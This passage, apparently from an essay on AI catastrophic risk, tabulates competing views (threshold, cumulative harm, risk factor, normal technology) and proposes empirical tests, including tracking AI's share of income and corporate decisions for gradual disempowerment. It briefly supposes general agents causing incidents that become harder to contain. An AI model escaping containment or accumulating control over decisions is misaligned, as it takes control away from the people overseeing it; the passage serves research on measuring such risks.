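| At a threshold of ability | Feeds and trading programs do damage that people can stop; incidents with general agents get harder to contain as the agents get better at planning | A narrow system causes a disaster that nobody can reverse |
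| Already, through harms that add up | Societies take longer to recover from each election dispute, market fall or power cut, even when AI's abilities stand still | Recovery stays as quick as before while use of AI grows |
| In the weakening of responses to other dangers | Places with more exposure to engagement-based feeds handle unrelated emergencies worse | Changing the feeds makes no difference to how people respond |
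| Nowhere special, because the harms are ordinary | Effects appear years after new abilities do, and harms fall once institutions respond | Severe harm follows soon after a model's release, before organizations have adopted it |

The threshold view and the normal-technology view both imply that feeds alone will not end civilisation, so another decade in which they don't would favour neither view. General agents are a better test, because the threshold view predicts that the danger will increase with their abilities, while the normal-technology view predicts that it will increase with their adoption. Researchers could compare the dates of serious incidents with the dates when new models appeared and when businesses began to rely on them.

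Gradual disempowerment needs a separate test because it could happen even with quick recoveries and a growing economy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Their account would gain support if those figures rose while workers' share of income fell well below 60%. A feed that became twice as good at holding people's attention would hardly change either figure.

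The risk-factor argument is the hardest to test because the emergencies that matter most are rare, but researchers could study smaller ones. During a flood or a disease outbreak, a platform could show official advice higher in the feeds of some randomly chosen towns and check whether more people there left in time or got vaccinated than elsewhere. A clear difference would show that ranking can affect how people respond to an emergency, though its effect on the survival of civilisation would remain a guess.
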